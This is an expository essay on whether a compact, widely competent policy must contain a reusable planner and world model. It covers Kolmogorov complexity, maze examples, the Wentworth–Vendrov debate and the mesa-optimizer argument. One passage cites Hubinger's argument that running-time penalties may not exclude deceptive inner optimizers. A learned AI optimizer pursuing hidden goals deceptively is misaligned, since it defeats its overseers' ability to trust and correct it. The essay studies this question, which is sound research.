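# Does compression force a general policy to reuse an internal planner and world model?

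## Policies, programs and the length of a description

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed, and its goal if it has one, to an action. Chess programs and rats in laboratory mazes both have policies. Some policies do well in far too many situations for a finite system to store a separate answer for each. According to the compression argument, a policy that is both small and widely competent must therefore consist of reusable parts, chiefly one that works out plans and one that represents the world. This matters to machine learning researchers because nobody designs the inside of a neural network by hand. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters until it behaves well, and researchers still have to discover what procedure those parameters carry out. If the argument holds, they could infer something about the inside of a system from its size and performance alone.

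Mazes can illustrate the terms used in this debate. In this example, each maze is a 20-by-20 grid with walls between some neighbouring squares and no loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares. The maze is the environment and the exit square is the goal. A task is an environment together with a goal, so changing the exit or the walls makes a new task. The environment distribution is the list of probabilities of the different mazes and exits.

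A world model is a part of a system, or information in it, that can be used to predict the results of actions. Here it would be a map of the walls, which shows whether a step north leads to the next square or into a wall. A planner takes in a goal from a broad class, such as any square of the grid, and returns a plan that achieves it, such as a list of moves. A heuristic picks or narrows down actions without working out their consequences. One example is "Prefer the direction that brings you closer to the exit in a straight line." In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (2022) explains that this heuristic comes from ignoring all the walls, solving the much easier problem that remains, and using the answer as a guide to the real one.

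*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) points out that a walker who keeps a hand on the left-hand wall will reach the exit of every loop-free maze without a map or a plan. In the grid above, the walk takes fewer than 800 steps because the walker goes through each of the 399 openings at most twice. So a policy can succeed at every task in a class without having a planner, if the class is narrow enough.

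### The shortest program

The standard measure of how short a description can be is Kolmogorov complexity. For a fixed general-purpose programming language, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x and halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop prints. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than the string.

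The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. In the maze, a list of the correct move for every pair of current square and exit has 400 × 399 = 159,600 entries. Each entry needs two bits to name one of four directions, so the list takes 319,200 bits. But a program can print the whole list from a map of the walls and a route-finding procedure. The map takes 760 bits, one for each place where a wall might stand, and the procedure takes perhaps a few thousand. K(list) is therefore at most a few thousand bits, and K(list|map) is at most the length of the procedure alone, whichever maze it is. Grünwald and Vitányi extend K to functions, defining it as the length of the shortest program that computes the right output for every input. A policy is a function from observations and goals to actions, so it also has a Kolmogorov complexity.

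The complexity of x depends on the language, but the invariance theorem bounds the difference. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every x, where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities in the two languages. To prove this for LISP and Java, suppose we have a compiler, written in LISP, that translates Java programs. Putting it in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x. The same argument with the languages swapped gives the bound in the other direction.

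The size of C is harder to establish. Andrei Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, compare C with the size of an interpreter for one language written in another. Based on the compact interpreters of the 8-bit era, they estimate roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits, though they call the analogy rough. Some languages are much leaner, and John Tromp compressed a universal program in combinatory logic to 425 bits. The theorem gives no upper limit on C, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that in practice C can be arbitrarily large.

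The choice of language hardly matters for long objects. The 319,200-bit list stays far longer than the map plus the route-finder even if a change of language adds 100,000 bits to their combined length. For short objects, the choice can decide which one counts as simpler. The left-hand rule and a route-finder are both short programs, and choosing a language with a built-in command for shortest routes makes the route-finder the simpler of the two. For this reason, Grünwald and Vitányi consider it not very meaningful to say only that an object has complexity b. Arguments from description length are therefore strong when they compare a huge table with a compact procedure, but weak when they rank one compact procedure above another.

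The problem gets worse when complexity appears in an exponent. Bauwens and colleagues report that Leonid Levin, one of the founders of the theory, thought only a few tens of bits of slack were acceptable in such cases. If the chance that training finds a policy halves with every extra bit of the policy's length, a shift of ten bits changes that chance by a factor of about a thousand.

K does not depend on running time. A very short program can solve the maze by trying every sequence of moves, shortest first, until one reaches the exit. For a route of 50 moves, that means trying up to 4^50 sequences, or about 10^30. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) gives a similar example, bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow to be useful.

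K is also uncomputable. If a program could compute it, a second program could use it to find the first string with complexity at least m, for any given number m. The second program and m together take about 2 log m bits plus a constant, and they are enough to print the string, so its complexity can be no higher than that. For large m this bound is below m, which is a contradiction. One can always prove an upper bound on K by producing a program and counting its bits. This is awkward for the compression argument, because producing a short policy that contains a planner shows that the behaviour has a short description but does not establish whether the shortest description contains a planner.

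### Behaviour and structure

Suppose there are two robots for the maze. The first stores the list of 159,600 moves as a lookup table, which is a policy that has an entry for each input it can handle and makes no use of what the inputs have in common. The second stores the map and the route-finder. Both robots make the same move from every square for every exit, so no test in this maze can tell them apart. Their behaviour, meaning which action follows which input, is identical, and so is K, because K is a property of the function and not of the machine. Their structure, meaning how each robot produces its action, is quite different, and so is the number of bits each stores.

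If one gap in the maze is closed and another opened, so that there are still no loops, the second robot needs only two corrected bits in its map. The first robot needs a separate correction for each table entry whose route used the old gap, because those entries now lead into a wall. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes excluding such tables with an upper limit on description length, and then raises the question of how much "agent structure" the remaining policies must have. Its working hypothesis is that this structure consists of a world model, a planning module, and a representation of values used to select among the predicted outcomes.

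A claim about a system's structure needs a test for whether the system has a separate part. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth defines a module by its interface, through which it exchanges only a limited kind of information with the rest of the system. A search module takes in a goal and returns a plan, and it exchanges no other information with its surroundings. Statisticians call such a boundary a Markov blanket, meaning that events inside the module are independent of events outside it, given the goal and the plan. Noise inside the module, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, doesn't break this independence because it carries no signal from outside.

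The interface of a world model is less clear. The model takes in observations, the search process queries it, and the goal probably refers to things it represents, but Wentworth calls the form of those queries "a wide-open question". He would give "no credit" to a theorem showing only that a system behaves as if it had these parts.

One reader replied to the post with a system that plans but fails the test. It starts with an arbitrary plan and draws a batch of possible world models. It scores each model and adjusts the plan slightly towards what would work in each, giving more weight to the models that score well. Then it draws a new batch. The reader thinks it ends up with the same plan as a system with separate parts, though generally after more computation. Its memory never holds a world model that represents its overall beliefs. If that is right, good planning alone cannot guarantee separate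 modules, and any guarantee would have to come from a further requirement, such as using few bits or little computation.

### Two meanings of search

Much of the argument between Wentworth and Vendrov is about whether training produces "search", and the two use the word differently. For Wentworth, a general-purpose search process takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it, by any method. His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store, who first looks for a free hour in the calendar and then picks whichever shop is close by at that time. The person never lists complete plans to choose from. The property that matters to Wentworth is that one can retarget the process by giving it a different goal.

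Vendrov uses "search" to mean a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best one. The more candidates it considers, the more search-like it is. His central example of something that does not search is a thermostat. Both men count A*, a route-finding algorithm that extends the most promising partial routes first, as search. It accepts any start and any exit, and it evaluates many possibilities along the way.

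They differ on direct methods of solving equations. Gauss–Jordan elimination solves a set of linear equations by adding multiples of the equations to one another until each unknown stands alone. It reaches the answer without trying any wrong ones. It can even solve the maze if we give the start the value 1 and the exit the value 0, and require every other square to have the average value of the squares it opens onto. This gives 398 equations in 398 unknowns. In the solution, the values fall steadily along the route from start to exit and stay constant along every dead end, so we can find the route by following the falling values.

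This solver does no searching by Vendrov's definition, since it compares no candidates, and he finds it "quite strange" to call elimination a search algorithm. It does search by the letter of Wentworth's definition, because it produces a plan for any start and exit. However, Wentworth excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems, and it is debatable whether linear equations are a broad enough class. Oliver Sourbut, in a comment on Wentworth's post, would class matrix inversion, a close relative of elimination, as a powerful heuristic. Another commenter, TurnTrout, suggested the name "general-purpose planning" for what Wentworth describes. "Planner" is the less confusing word, and the maze solver is a planner whether or not it compares candidates. Both claims can therefore be true of one network, which may contain a planner in Wentworth's sense and do hardly any search in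 Vendrov's.

The question is whether a policy of limited size that does well on many different tasks must contain a planner and a world model that it reuses across tasks. According to the compression argument, it must, because one planner and one world model take far fewer bits than a separate answer for every task. Vendrov objects that real systems have limited computation as well as limited space, and that on a fixed computation budget a bundle of heuristics may well do better than comparing many candidates. A third view is that the policy reuses the world model across tasks but can choose actions differently in each. A fourth is that a policy need not reuse anything unless we assume something about the environments, since arbitrary environments may have nothing in common.

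## The case that compact general policies reuse a search process

The best-known version of the compression argument comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked when training will produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because a person searched through the possible designs and the cap is only the result. This definition is narrower than Wentworth's, which covers planning by any method.

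Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In some tasks, good performance requires a complex policy.
2. Among policies that perform equally well, training favours the more compact ones.
3. A search procedure is a short description of the complex policy it produces.
4. So in those tasks, training favours policies that contain a search procedure.

Premises 1 and 3 don't contradict each other, because "complex" describes the table of correct actions and "short" describes the program that generates it. The table is complex in that it is long and has no obvious pattern, as was the 319,200-bit list of moves for the 20-by-20 maze.

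Hubinger and colleagues give Go, chess and shogi as examples. These games have far too many positions to store, but one strategy works in all of them: looking ahead through possible moves and replies, using a heuristic to choose which lines to follow. By contrast, if someone labels 1,000 photographs by flipping a coin, any policy that gets every label right needs about 1,000 bits for the labels alone. The argument therefore applies to tasks that vary in their details but share high-level features. A toy model in the same paper suggests that the advantage of search grows as environments become more diverse.

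The board games support premise 3 better than they support the conclusion. In the programs the 2019 paper refers to, people wrote the tree search by hand and training supplied only the heuristics. Those programs are evidence that search is a compact way to play well, but they don't show whether training would have found the search on its own.

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons for premise 2. A network has a fixed number of parameters, so training has to fit as much performance as it can into them. Designers often add penalties for large parameters or make parts of the network share parameters. Some network designs also seem biased toward simple functions without any penalty. But they note that gradient descent, the standard training method, sets each parameter directly, so it lacks the bottleneck that biological evolution faces in having to specify a brain through a much smaller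 amount of DNA. Gradient descent also changes a network in small steps, so it may never reach a planner if a partly built one doesn't improve performance.

Thane Ruthenis pointed out in a comment on Wentworth's post that systems in the real world often face new situations, for which they cannot have memorised the answers. This would favour general methods even if training did not favour shorter policies. Wentworth agreed that he had overlooked this. However, the pressure favours any rule that carries over to new situations, whether or not the rule involves search.

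### One long maze in bits

The argument can apply even when training uses only one environment. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network to output a path through a single long and complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, but a general method for finding paths through mazes has a fairly short description. If training selects strongly enough for short descriptions, it might produce a network that can solve all mazes after training on just one.

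Suppose the correct path through a maze passes 3,000 junctions, with two ways on at each, and a route-finder that reads the maze from its input is 2,000 bits long, or about 250 characters of program text. Storing the turns takes one bit per junction, or 3,000 bits, so the route-finder is 1,000 bits shorter. With only 1,000 junctions, the list of turns would be half the length of the route-finder.

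The example assumes that nobody can predict the turns. If the correct turn were left nine times out of ten, a good code would compress the list to about 1,400 bits, again making it shorter than the route-finder.

It also assumes that the maze is in the input, so that the policy doesn't have to store it. Suppose instead that the network receives only the number of the current junction and has to store the map in its parameters. The map and the route-finder then make up a program that prints the 3,000 turns. If those turns are random, no program much shorter than 3,000 bits can print them, so the map and the route-finder together need about 3,000 bits or more. Planning therefore saves no space for a single route through a memorised maze, but it starts to when the policy has to handle many exits in the same maze.

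The 2,000 bits are a length in some programming language, and a neural network is not written in that language. By Bauwens and colleagues' estimates, a change of language could easily more than cancel a 1,000-bit reduction. The example also ignores running time. The list gives the next move at once, whereas the route-finder may have to explore most of the maze first.

Finally, the example compares the route-finder only with the list. If the maze has no loops, a program could simulate a walker who keeps one hand on the left-hand wall. It could then delete the detours into dead ends from the walker's path. That program might well be shorter than a route-finder that handles every maze.

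### Does training favour short policies?

Wentworth gives a more specific reason for premise 2. The fewer parameters a policy needs, the more are free to vary, so more settings of the network produce that policy. This makes training more likely to find it.

In a hypothetical network with a million on-off parameters, a route-finder might work whenever 2,000 of them have particular values, whatever the values of the other 998,000. The route-finder would then take up 2^−2000 of all possible settings. A list of turns that fixes 3,000 parameters would take up 2^−3000. The route-finder's share is 2^1000 times larger, so if training picked at random among the settings that solve the maze, it would almost never pick the list.

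Part of this reasoning is a theorem, which says that a function that takes up a large volume of parameter space has a short description. Suppose a fraction 2^−k of all parameter settings produce some function. A code that gives shorter names to more common functions can then name this one in about k bits. A fixed program can decode the name by going through every setting and computing which function it produces. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) explains that this program can be short, because it only reads a list of parameters, fills in the network and evaluates it on every input.

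Wentworth's argument depends on the converse, that a short description implies a large volume of parameter space, and this doesn't follow. A route-finder that takes 250 characters of code may constrain millions of parameters in a network that has to implement the same loop with layers of arithmetic.

The experimental evidence is also indirect. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) studies networks that compute Boolean functions, which take in a few bits and return one. The researchers write a function's outputs for all inputs as a string and estimate its complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which counts the new patterns along the string. Random parameters produce simple functions far more often than complex ones, across a wide range of ways to draw them. Even among functions with equally many ones and zeros, a regular string such as 0101… turns up more often than a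 scrambled one. The bias breaks down under some settings, though these are unusual in practice.

A Lempel–Ziv measure detects only repetition. It assigns the maze's 3,000 random turns the same complexity whether or not a short program can compute them from the walls. These experiments therefore support the claim that networks are biased towards repetitive behaviour. They don't show whether networks are also biased towards behaviour that looks irregular but can be generated by a short program, which is the kind of behaviour a planner produces.

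Random sampling also gives different results from actual training. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied small image classifiers whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings fit all the training images and how accurate those settings are on new images, then compared the most common accuracy with that of gradient descent. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical setting in their base network got 28.5% of new images right, against 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%.

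The gap shrank with more data in most of their comparisons. This is encouraging for Wentworth's account, because volume explains more of the outcome as the data grow. But volume predicted the outcome poorly when data were scarce, and the largest training set had only 600 images. The networks did not need to plan, so the result bears on premise 2 in general but provides little evidence about planners.

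Vendrov challenged the volume argument in the comments on Wentworth's post. He asked why engineers can't shrink GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size if most parameters are free to vary. In his experience, performance fell sharply once a model was cut to about half its size. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a region in which half the directions are free is already very large. He added that the free directions need not line up with individual parameters, so there may be no parameters to delete. He had some mathematics suggesting that the region's size depends on how many independent features the network computes. He thought this resembled a measure of complexity, but wasn't sure it was Kolmogorov complexity. His reply answers the point about shrinking, but leaves open whether planners in particular take up much volume.

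### Where the heuristics come from

Wentworth argues that if training favours compactness, it will favour a few general pieces over many special ones, provided that the network can express them and the tasks vary enough. One difficulty is that search is slow without heuristics, and heuristics are specialised. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with planning a road trip but is useless for moderating an online debate. If every task needs its own heuristics, a shared planner saves a few thousand bits, while the bits spent on heuristics keep growing with the number of tasks.

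Wentworth has two answers, and under both the policy doesn't have to store separate information for every task. One is that general methods can generate heuristics. The best understood of these methods is relaxation, which drops some of a problem's constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance as a heuristic. The policy only has to store the method, because it can work out the heuristics when it needs them.

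*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes a program that does this automatically. FF reads a task as a set of facts, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, facts it makes true and facts it makes false. For example, driving a truck from the depot to the shop makes "the truck is at the shop" true and "the truck is at the depot" false. FF relaxes the task by ignoring everything that actions make false, so the truck then counts as being in both places. Because facts are never removed, FF can find a plan for the relaxed task in polynomial time (the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the task's size). FF uses the number of actions in that plan to estimate the distance to the goal in the original task.

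FF's estimate can be quite good. Suppose one key opens two doors, and both doors must be open. An earlier program, HSP, adds up the steps for each goal separately, so it counts picking up the key twice and gets four steps. FF extracts a whole relaxed plan, which includes picking up the key only once, and gets the correct answer of three. FF beat every other fully automatic planner at a competition in 2000.

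FF isn't guaranteed to work quickly on every task, as Hoffmann and Nebel acknowledge. It does well on the usual benchmark problems because these have a simple structure, and its designers used many of the same problems while developing it. On tasks with dead ends, its fast search can fail, and FF then has to start again with a slower, more thorough one. Relaxation also depends on how the problem is described. FF receives its problem already divided into facts and effects, so it can drop one kind of effect and keep the rest. As Leon Lang noted under Wentworth's post, "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction until one has a suitable way to describe the problem. A network would also have to learn that description, which would add to the total length of its policy.

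Wentworth's other answer is that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but hardly on the goal. For example, a person with little free time benefits from checking their calendar for a gap first, whether they are planning a holiday or a trip to the cinema. He thinks this happens because the same few constraints in an environment apply to most goals a person might pursue there.

In the short talk *Mazes and Duality*, Wentworth shows how this works in a maze. If a line along the walls from one side of the maze to the other crosses only one gap, every route between the two halves must go through that gap, so finding such a route splits into two smaller problems. The same line works for any start above it and any exit below it. But finding the line will probably take as much work as solving the maze, so it is worth finding only if several problems use it.

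*Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives evidence that one heuristic can serve a whole environment. The researchers used eight planning domains, such as stacking blocks and transporting goods. For each domain, a language model wrote 25 heuristics as Python functions, and the researchers kept the one that did best on the training tasks. They then used it for 90 new tasks in the same domain, most of them much larger. The largest block-stacking task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in testing. Throughout, they used the same search procedure, which always continued from the state that the heuristic rated closest to the goal.

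With the specialised heuristics that the model DeepSeek R1 wrote, the planner solved 373 of the 720 test tasks. It solved 243 with FF's relaxation heuristic and 120 with no heuristic. But in the Floortile domain, it solved more tasks with FF's heuristic (ten) than with the specialised ones (four).

These results support Wentworth's claim about goals, since one function per domain worked for many different goals. Performance also depended heavily on the heuristics. The same search solved three times as many tasks with good heuristics as with none, and domain-specific heuristics usually outperformed the general method for generating heuristics. A system that meets only a few environments might therefore do better to store a heuristic for each. Because people wrote the search in this experiment, the results don't show whether training would produce one.

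### Search on subproblems

Wentworth thinks the recursive structure of search favours a planner that accepts any goal over one with a single fixed goal. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco. These are route-finding problems too, so the planner can call itself with a different destination.

A planner that could only aim for Seattle couldn't plan routes to the intermediate cities. The policy would need a separate planner for each of them, or some other method. A planner that takes the destination as an input needs hardly any extra bits, because a variable simply replaces the word "Seattle" in the program. Compactness therefore favors a planner that accepts any goal, even in a system with only one final goal. This is the strongest part of Wentworth's version, since it explains why a planner should be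 reusable as well as present.

Vendrov accepted that recursion creates a stronger bias towards search, but only in recurrent networks, which can reuse the same parameters. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pass their input through a fixed series of layers. Each layer has its own parameters, so a planner that calls itself within one pass would need a copy for every level, and much of the saving would be lost. Transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them back can repeat a computation, so the objection is weaker for them.

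Wentworth also expects planners to store the answers to common subproblems and look them up later. This makes search faster but the policy longer. If a trained network contains many stored answers, then both speed and compactness mattered in its training.

### The general inequality

Sharing any part saves space when defining it once and referring to it takes fewer bits than repeating it. *SkillZip* (2026), a method for shortening the written instructions that AI agents follow, uses this rule to decide when to merge passages. If a passage takes L bits and occurs r times, and each reference takes s bits, merging saves space when L + rs < rL.

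For policies, suppose a system must achieve n different goals in one environment. It can store a separate policy for each goal, which costs

K(policy 1) + K(policy 2) + … + K(policy n).

Or it can store one world model, one planner and a list of goals, which costs

K(model) + K(planner) + K(goal 1) + … + K(goal n) + glue.

The glue is whatever connects the parts, such as the code that translates a goal into terms that the world model uses. The factored version is shorter when

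n > (K(model) + K(planner) + glue) / (average K(policy) − average K(goal)),

as long as the average policy takes more bits than the average goal.

In the 20-by-20 maze, a table for a single exit has 399 moves and takes 798 bits. The factored version takes 760 bits for the map, 2,000 for the planner and 100 for the glue, or 2,860 in total, plus 9 bits to name each exit. For three exits, separate tables take 2,394 bits and the factored version takes 2,887, so the tables are shorter. For four exits, the tables take 3,192 bits and the factored version takes 2,896. For all 400, the tables take 319,200 bits and the factored version takes 6,460.

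The saving depends on goals being much shorter than policies. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can assign an objective to anything, even a bottle cap, by choosing one that rewards exactly what it does. Such a goal is as long as the policy it describes, so a planner that needs such goals saves nothing. The formula also assumes a single environment. With many environments, the policy has to read each map from its input, as in the long maze, or store a model of each one. If it stores the models, K(model) becomes a sum too, and it stays small only if the environments have something in common.

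The glue around a shared planner can also grow when two tasks seem to call for the same plan but differ in some detail. *SkillZip* faces the same problem with rules. It does not merge two rules that look identical if they apply under incompatible conditions, because the merged rule would be wrong in some cases.

The inequality compares only two designs. A policy that shares the map but chooses its moves by some simple rule might be shorter than either.

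The inequality also does not establish that training pushes policies towards the shorter version. *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) describes agents trained with an explicit objective of keeping the description of their successful action sequences short. According to a theorem in the paper, a set of skills that compresses the successes seen so far should, given enough examples, compress future ones from the same source nearly as well. But the theorem assumes that successful sequences consist of a limited number of reusable patterns, which is plausible for household tasks, where an agent usually explores, takes an object, changes it and delivers it. The designers built the pressure towards reuse into the objective, so this work cannot show that ordinary training supplies such pressure.

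### Where the rivals disagree

Vendrov rejects the version of premise 2 that the argument needs, because he thinks gradient descent doesn't reward short descriptions enough to outweigh the computation that search uses. He makes an exception for domains such as randomised mazes, which offer few shortcuts.

Those who think policies mainly share the world model can accept premises 1 and 2 but deny that premise 3 identifies the right shared part. They think most of the saving may come from storing the model, which takes K(model) bits, only once.

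The view that nothing needs to be shared is also an objection to premise 3. A search procedure is a short description of the correct actions only if the tasks have structure it can use. For an arbitrary collection of environments, the correct actions may be like the coin-flip labels and have no description much shorter than the full list.

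## The case that limited computation favours heuristics

The shortest program for a task can be far too slow to use, as bogosort is. Vendrov thinks people overlook this because programmers' time is usually worth more than the computer's. Programmers write the shortest program they can that solves the problem exactly, which is usually some form of search.

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov imagines a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training looks for the parameters that give the best approximate answer within those limits. Any computation the network uses to compare candidate answers is unavailable for a better direct policy. He therefore thinks the result may well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

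His example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. He considers it superhuman, but thinks it very likely does not evaluate many possibilities before it acts. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, uses a tree search to evaluate tens of thousands of positions before each move. Vendrov was less sure about AlphaZero's network without the tree search, because it was trained to imitate the search's results.

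The objection applies only to comparing candidates. Vendrov accepts that training might produce networks that represent outcomes and steer towards goals, as a thermostat does when it compares the current temperature with the desired one. His argument therefore leaves open whether a network has a world model.

### Charging for running time

Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that includes running time. The Levin complexity of a string x, written Kt(x), is the smallest value of

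length of p in bits + log₂(number of steps p takes)

over all programs p that print x. The logarithm reflects an exchange between storage and search. Given a short test for the right answer, a program can replace k stored bits by trying all 2^k strings of that length. This takes about 2^k steps, and the logarithm of 2^k is k. The measure therefore charges about the same for finding k bits by brute force as for storing them.

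Comparing four policies for the 20-by-20 maze shows how much the penalty on computation time matters. Each policy must give the next move for any square and exit, and keeps no record between moves. The first tries every sequence of moves, shortest first. The second uses the map and the route-finder. The third stores signposts, and the fourth stores the full table of moves.

The signposts work because the maze has no loops. Suppose it divides into 20 connected regions of 20 squares each. From any square outside a region, all the squares in that region lie in the same direction, so one signpost is enough for the whole region. Each square needs 19 signposts for the other regions and 19 for the other squares in its own region. At two bits per signpost, all 400 squares need 30,400 bits. Another 4,000 bits record which region each square belongs to and its number within the region.

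| Policy | Length in bits | Steps per move | Length + log₂(steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 1,260 | about 2^106, for a 50-move route | 1,366 |
| Map and route-finder | 2,760 | about 4,000 | 2,772 |
| Signposts | 34,600 | about 5 | 34,602 |
| Full table | 319,300 | 1 | 319,300 |

The lengths include guesses for the program code, from 100 bits for the table to 2,000 for the route-finder.

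Levin's measure puts the four policies in the same order as length alone, because doubling the running time adds only one bit to a policy's score. A fixed limit on steps has a much larger effect. The route-finder is the shortest policy that works when the limit is 10,000 steps per move, but the signposts are the shortest when it is ten. The signposts are heuristics, since they pick a move without working out where it leads, and they take up about a ninth of the space of the table. So a policy can be compact, fast and correct without doing any search. This supports Vendrov's conclusion, but also shows that it depends on a strict limit rather than a mild preference for speed.

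However, the signposts work for only one maze. If every task has a new maze, the policy has to work out new signposts each time, which takes longer than finding one route. Vendrov therefore makes an exception for randomised mazes.

Planning in a small maze would even fit within the limits of his imaginary network. For a maze of 400 squares, we close off the walker's current square and make a 400-by-400 grid of numbers that records which squares can be reached from each square within one move. Multiplying the grid by itself gives the squares within two moves. Repeating this with each new grid gives four moves, then eight, and nine rounds cover every possible route. The walker should step to the neighbour that is still connected to the exit. Each round takes 400³, or 64 million, multiplications and additions, but for a maze ten times as wide and ten times as high, it would take 64 trillion.

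Chess programs can make a similar trade between computation and storage. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines "computational depth" as the least work needed to produce an output from a program close to the shortest. Producing a deep output with less work can require a much longer program. For example, a chess engine can look up endgame results in a stored table instead of calculating them. A transformer can also play strongly without searching during the game if it was trained on move values that an engine had already computed by search.

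### What a loop costs in a network

In a programming language, a loop that runs an L-bit body n times takes about L + log₂ n bits to write, because the program stores only the body and the number of repetitions. A feedforward network uses each layer only once per pass, so the same loop needs n copies of the body, or about nL bits. With a 1,000-bit body and 50 repetitions, the loop takes about 1,006 bits in code and 50,000 in the network.

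The 2022 post *Searching for Search* applies this point to evaluation functions, which score the candidates in a search. A transformer that needs such a function at several stages has to learn it separately for each one. This also hinders training, because gradient descent adjusts each layer's weights separately and improving one copy doesn't improve the others.

A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so one copy of an evaluation function can score many candidates at once if they are at different positions. But in a single pass it can't score a candidate, improve it and send it back to the same layer. Repetition therefore requires extra copies of the weights mainly when a method needs many rounds. In the maze, exploring outwards one square at a time would take 50 copies for a 50-move route, while the grid method would take nine.

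*Searching for Search* also suggests a form of search that might suit transformers. A network could compute a rough solution in its early layers, use it to identify constraints, and then use those constraints to improve the solution. This is speculation, and the post leaves open whether transformers use only heuristics.

### The concession of 2019

Hubinger and colleagues had already accepted part of this objection. They expected a penalty on running time to work against mesa-optimizers, because training would then compute useful heuristics in advance instead of leaving the network to do that work when it runs. They also noted that developers often use far more computation to train a model than to run it. In such cases, they thought a network of finely tuned heuristics was generally better.

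Their toy model shows when search is worthwhile. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of options. Suppose training can supply P bits in total and the environment has N variants, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training spends f(x) bits on building a network that can supply x bits of its own whenever it runs, and divides the rest among the variants. Each variant then receives

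(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

Let P be 10,000 and f(x) be 100x. With ten variants and no internal search, each variant receives 1,000 bits from training. Each bit of internal search adds one bit per variant but takes away ten bits of training, so search is a net loss. With 1,000 variants, each receives only ten bits from training without search, and each bit of search takes away only a tenth of a bit. Search is worthwhile whenever the number of variants, N, is above 100.

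A footnote in the paper adds that the network's computation limits x. If the network finds plans by comparing candidates, it needs about 2^x candidates to gain x bits. Comparing 1,000 candidates would give roughly ten bits, raising the total for each of the 1,000 variants from 10 to 19. Gaining twenty bits would require about a million candidates. Variety in the environment favours search, but limited computation can keep the gain small unless the network has a more efficient way to find plans.

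The paper also conjectures that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple operations on bits. Its size is its number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. The conjecture is appealing partly because a circuit has to contain every operation it performs, including those used on candidates it rejects. But Hubinger and colleagues call it speculative. Even if it is true, it rules out only search guided by an explicitly represented objective, so the smallest circuit might still plan by a direct method such as elimination.

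Hubinger later argued, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, that even a heavy penalty on running time would not reliably exclude dangerous inner optimizers, because a fast program might itself have to learn how to do the task. Vendrov replied that this assumes search is the way to do the task with the least computation, which he doubts for modern tasks and networks. He added that Hubinger was asking about the worst case, while his own question was about what normally happens.

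### What Vendrov conceded

Part of the disagreement was only about the word "search", since Wentworth agreed that listing and evaluating complete plans is very inefficient.

Wentworth's stronger reply was that general methods, such as relaxation, can generate heuristics. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Vendrov accepted this as a strong argument for expecting something like A* in trained networks. He wrote that the post had changed his mind substantially, despite the extra computation such algorithms need, and added the argument to the caveats in his own post.

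He did not accept the compression argument itself, at least for networks as people trained them in 2022. He thought gradient descent favours small weights rather than short descriptions.

### Small weights and short programs

The size of a network's weights is usually measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay, a common training technique, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Vendrov thinks this is why large networks learn rules that work on new data. Bushnaq replied that he had some mathematics hinting that a small norm and a short description might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov said that if the two exerted about the same pressure, that would be "definitely a crux for me".

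*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a version of this equivalence for looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with a growing memory, until they halt. The weights must be multiples of a fixed small number. For functions of high complexity K, the smallest possible norm is then close to K/log₂ K, in suitable units.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. A weight's value holds only a few bits, but specifying which connection it belongs to takes many more. A network with 65,536 nonzero weights needs about 16 bits to locate each one, so it can hold roughly a million bits. Conversely, Musat shows how to turn a program into a network that uses almost all of this capacity.

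This supports the compression argument, but the theorem concerns only the weight setting with the smallest norm, which gradient descent may not find. Musat's preliminary work also suggests that drawing weights at random from the usual distributions does not favour functions with short programs in the same way. Finally, a looped network can run for any number of steps, while Vendrov's network has a limited running time.

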